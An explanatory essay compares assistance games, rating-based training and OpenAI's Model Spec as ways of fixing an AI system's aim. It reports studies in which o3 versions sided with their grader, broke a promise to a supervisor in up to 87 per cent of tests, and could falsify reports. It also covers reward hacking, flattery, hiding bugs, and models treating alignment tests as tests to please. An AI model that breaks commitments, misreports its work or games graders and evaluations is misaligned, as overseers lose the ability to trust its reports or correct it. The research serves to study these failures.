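In a user study, each participant built the same house once for practice, then alone and with three helpers in random order. Participants rated the assistance-game assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the one that copied an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. The assistance-game assistant also significantly reduced the number of blocks they placed or broke themselves. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it would break the other excess blocks.

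These results are good evidence about understanding. The network learned to infer a complicated goal from a few moves, and an assistant trained with an imperfect model of humans still helped real people, as defenders of the separation claim would expect.

The evidence about its aim is weaker. While the assistant plans, its calculation includes the scoring rule R, so its aim is partly fixed by construction. But in a test with an imitation-based player, it built 27 per cent of the house both with planning and without it. When the researchers switched planning off, the assistant acted directly on the network's suggestions, so its decisions used no formula for the player's reward and depended only on habits learned in training.

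The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses. On ordinary houses, an assistant that had learned to *finish houses* would look exactly like one that had learned to *build what the player wants*, so counting blocks can't distinguish them. They would differ if a player wanted a ruin with half its roof missing, because the first assistant would start repairing the roof. But an assistant that repairs the roof might simply have misread the player, since ruins are rare. Testers can check by reading the network's predicted blueprint. If the blueprint leaves out half the roof and the assistant builds it anyway, the fault is more likely to be in its aim than in its beliefs.

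### When approval stands in for reward

Developers have mostly trained chatbots using human ratings. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict which response they prefer, and the chatbot is trained to score well on those predictions. This method uses the rater's approval as a proxy for the user's reward. The fault is in the training objective, so even a chatbot that learned it perfectly would aim at approval instead of the user's reward.

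Raters usually compare conversations that differ only in the last message. *AssistanceZero* points out that this discourages a chatbot from asking questions whose benefit comes several messages later. In an assistance game, the score covers the whole interaction, so the later benefit of a question can outweigh the drawback of asking it.

The researchers did not train a Minecraft assistant on human ratings. More than half of an assistant's moves are usually steps from one place to another, and a rater would struggle to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. The case that assistance games have an advantage over training on ratings therefore still rests on an argument about incentives, without direct measurement.

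They also sketch an assistance game for language models. One model would play a user with a task from a long list, and another would read the task's description and judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would gain nothing, because the judge would still mark it down. For programming tasks, hidden tests could replace the judge, which would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs that the user hasn't noticed. This improves on asking the user, but the judge's verdict is only a proxy for the reward, and a language model might learn to optimize for the verdict instead.

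### Which party a model sides with

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for this kind of aim in versions of o3, an OpenAI model. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores it. A reward-seeking model and one that serves its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers had to make the model believe that the grader rewarded something else.

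They did this by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while in the other's these preferences are swapped. Both copies then took a test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish a programming task only by breaking that promise.

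The table shows how often the model broke its promise. Both versions come from a training run that was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both cases. A model that served OpenAI's leadership would have broken the promise more often in the right-hand column. A similar pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify a report.

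Using two opposed parties matters because a model may treat one party's wishes as evidence of another's. In an early experiment, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law favoured a certain style of code. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. An assistant with the right aim could likewise follow a grader because it took the grader's scores as evidence of what the user wanted. If it believed the user wanted the opposite, it would not have this reason to follow the grader.

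The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, on four versions of o3 and 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Its choices between those other parties changed less. The trend toward the grader was strong on some tasks and uncertain on others. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but it often failed with the model trained to please users.

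These results concern programming tasks and an automated grader, so they don't show how often chatbots trained on human ratings come to aim at the ratings. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, and did not find that the training taught the model to serve its grader.

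The Minecraft assistant probably couldn't have become reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), by one of the researchers behind the o3 study, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A program playing a boat-racing game did this by spinning in circles, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. A network trained only on blocks and players presumably has no such concept either. A language model, however, has been trained on a lot of text about how developers train language models, so it could play the same assistance game and learn a different aim.

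### Why training spreads some aims

Some researchers now borrow mathematics from evolutionary biology to explain which traits become more common in training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait to how closely the trait goes with success. For a trait that each response either has or lacks, the simplest version is

rate of change ∝ p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

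where p is the share of responses that have the trait. If flattering responses earn 0.1 more than others and half of all responses flatter, the right-hand side is 0.025. If one response in a hundred flatters, it is about 0.001, so flattery spreads 25 times more slowly. If no response ever flatters, training has nothing to reinforce.

A trait can spread without causing the reward if it is correlated with something that does. In a test of the equation, researchers rewarded actions for their quality and made a separate trait correlate with quality. The trait became more common, as the equation predicts. Similarly, a tendency to finish every house would spread in Minecraft training because it usually goes along with building what the player wants.

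The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar finding in a much larger project. The project's researchers could predict how a behaviour would change during reinforcement learning from how common it was beforehand and how much the reward function favoured it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They hope it will help researchers find the pressures that produce misaligned traits, and test claims about those traits that have so far rested mostly on qualitative arguments.

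One such claim is that varied training encourages reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* supports it with a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking comes to dominate, even if it is very rare at first, when the training tasks are diverse enough. This happens because working out what the grader rewards helps in every task, unlike a trick that works in one task but is useless in most others. The claim, if true, would be a problem for assistance games, because a useful assistant has to train with many kinds of people and tasks.

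However, working out what the *person* wants is just as general. If the grader always scores an action by what it is worth to the person, an assistant that serves the person scores as well as one that seeks reward from the grader, and variety gives neither an advantage. The reward-seeking assistant scores higher only where it can anticipate the grader's mistakes. An accurate grader therefore removes the pressure towards reward-seeking, but not any reward-seeking that is already there.

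### A written norm as a target

Developers also describe in words how their models should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. OpenAI announced a new version in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Models should serve what people value and treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of it. This is close to the design of an assistance game.

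But a written norm leaves much more open than a reward function does. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the Spec's values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These can conflict, and no formula sets their weights. Users direct the model only within limits set by developers, who work within limits set by OpenAI. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. A model could meet this standard of conduct without anything like Batson's concern. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that OpenAI dropped an earlier section on loving humanity and described such cuts as retiring style guidance.

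The Spec also departs from an assistance game in how it treats a person's mistakes. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes warn against following instructions only literally, seeking immediate approval, and having a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made.

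Under the Spec, the model should leave the decision with the user however confident its prediction is, and should support correction and shutdown. The assistant that was 98 per cent sure its user wanted cake would fail this standard. In principle, the standard avoids the problem of fully updated deference, in which an assistant stops deferring once it has learned all it usefully can.

Developers still have to train the norm into the network, and a model can know a norm without following it. Højmark and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which a late version of o3 recalled from the invented documents that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. The model then reasoned that the grader would run tests, made the promise and broke it. They chose this example for its clarity, but it is consistent with the 87 per cent in the table. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not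 yet fully reflect the Spec, and Newsroom America reports that the company is exploring new training methods to help them learn its values.

The Spec is therefore fixed in a weaker sense than the reward function in an assistance game. The game's rules guarantee that the assistant maximises the person's reward, while OpenAI can revise the Spec, a model has to interpret it, and training may not make the model act on it. But a network trained on an assistance game also lacks that guarantee, because the rules describe an ideal player and the network may not be one.

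### What a clear target is good for

Defenders of assistance games can accept this and still argue that a clear target makes training safer. Suppose a programming assistant sometimes hides a bug instead of fixing it, and raters, who rarely notice, score those responses 0.1 higher because they look finished. By the Price equation, training on ratings makes hiding bugs more common. If hidden tests decide the reward instead, those responses lose points and hiding bugs becomes rarer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives this some support, since it found that changes to the reward function accurately predicted how far training suppressed misbehaviour.

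A fixed aim also gives testers something to check against. In the Minecraft game, the blueprint determines whether each block is right, so testers can look for cases where the assistant understood the player and still did something else. Written norms are harder to test, though better than nothing. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert et al., 2026) describes advantages for developers and society in writing them down, but lists eight open problems in writing them for safe and desirable behaviour.

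The reply is right but incomplete, and it is a good reason to prefer hidden tests to a rater's first impression. But a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score as well as a model that serves the user. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that more varied training would remove reward-seeking, and they expect it to distort alignment tests too. Some models in their study recognised a conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and sided with the user because they expected the test to reward that.

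Their method of changing a model's beliefs could also test an assistant trained on an assistance game. One copy would learn that its user wants thorough answers and its grader rewards short ones, and another would learn the reverse. If the assistant's aim is the user's reward, both copies should give the kind of answer they believe the user wants. Because the researchers choose what each copy believes, they can run the test without a full description of what a real person wants, which nobody has.
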